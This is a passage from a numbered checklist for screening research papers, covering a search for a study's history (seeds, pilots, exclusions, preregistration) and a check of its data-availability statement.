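8. **Search for the history of the study (one minute).** Try "seed", "pilot", "excluded", "failed" and "preregistered". Trouble: the authors never say how many set-ups they tried, or they explain an exclusion only by its effect on the results.
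9. **Read the data statement (one minute).** Look for individual results, run dates and code. Trouble: "available on request". Navaie's scoring rules give no credit for that phrase unless the authors explain exactly how to get access.
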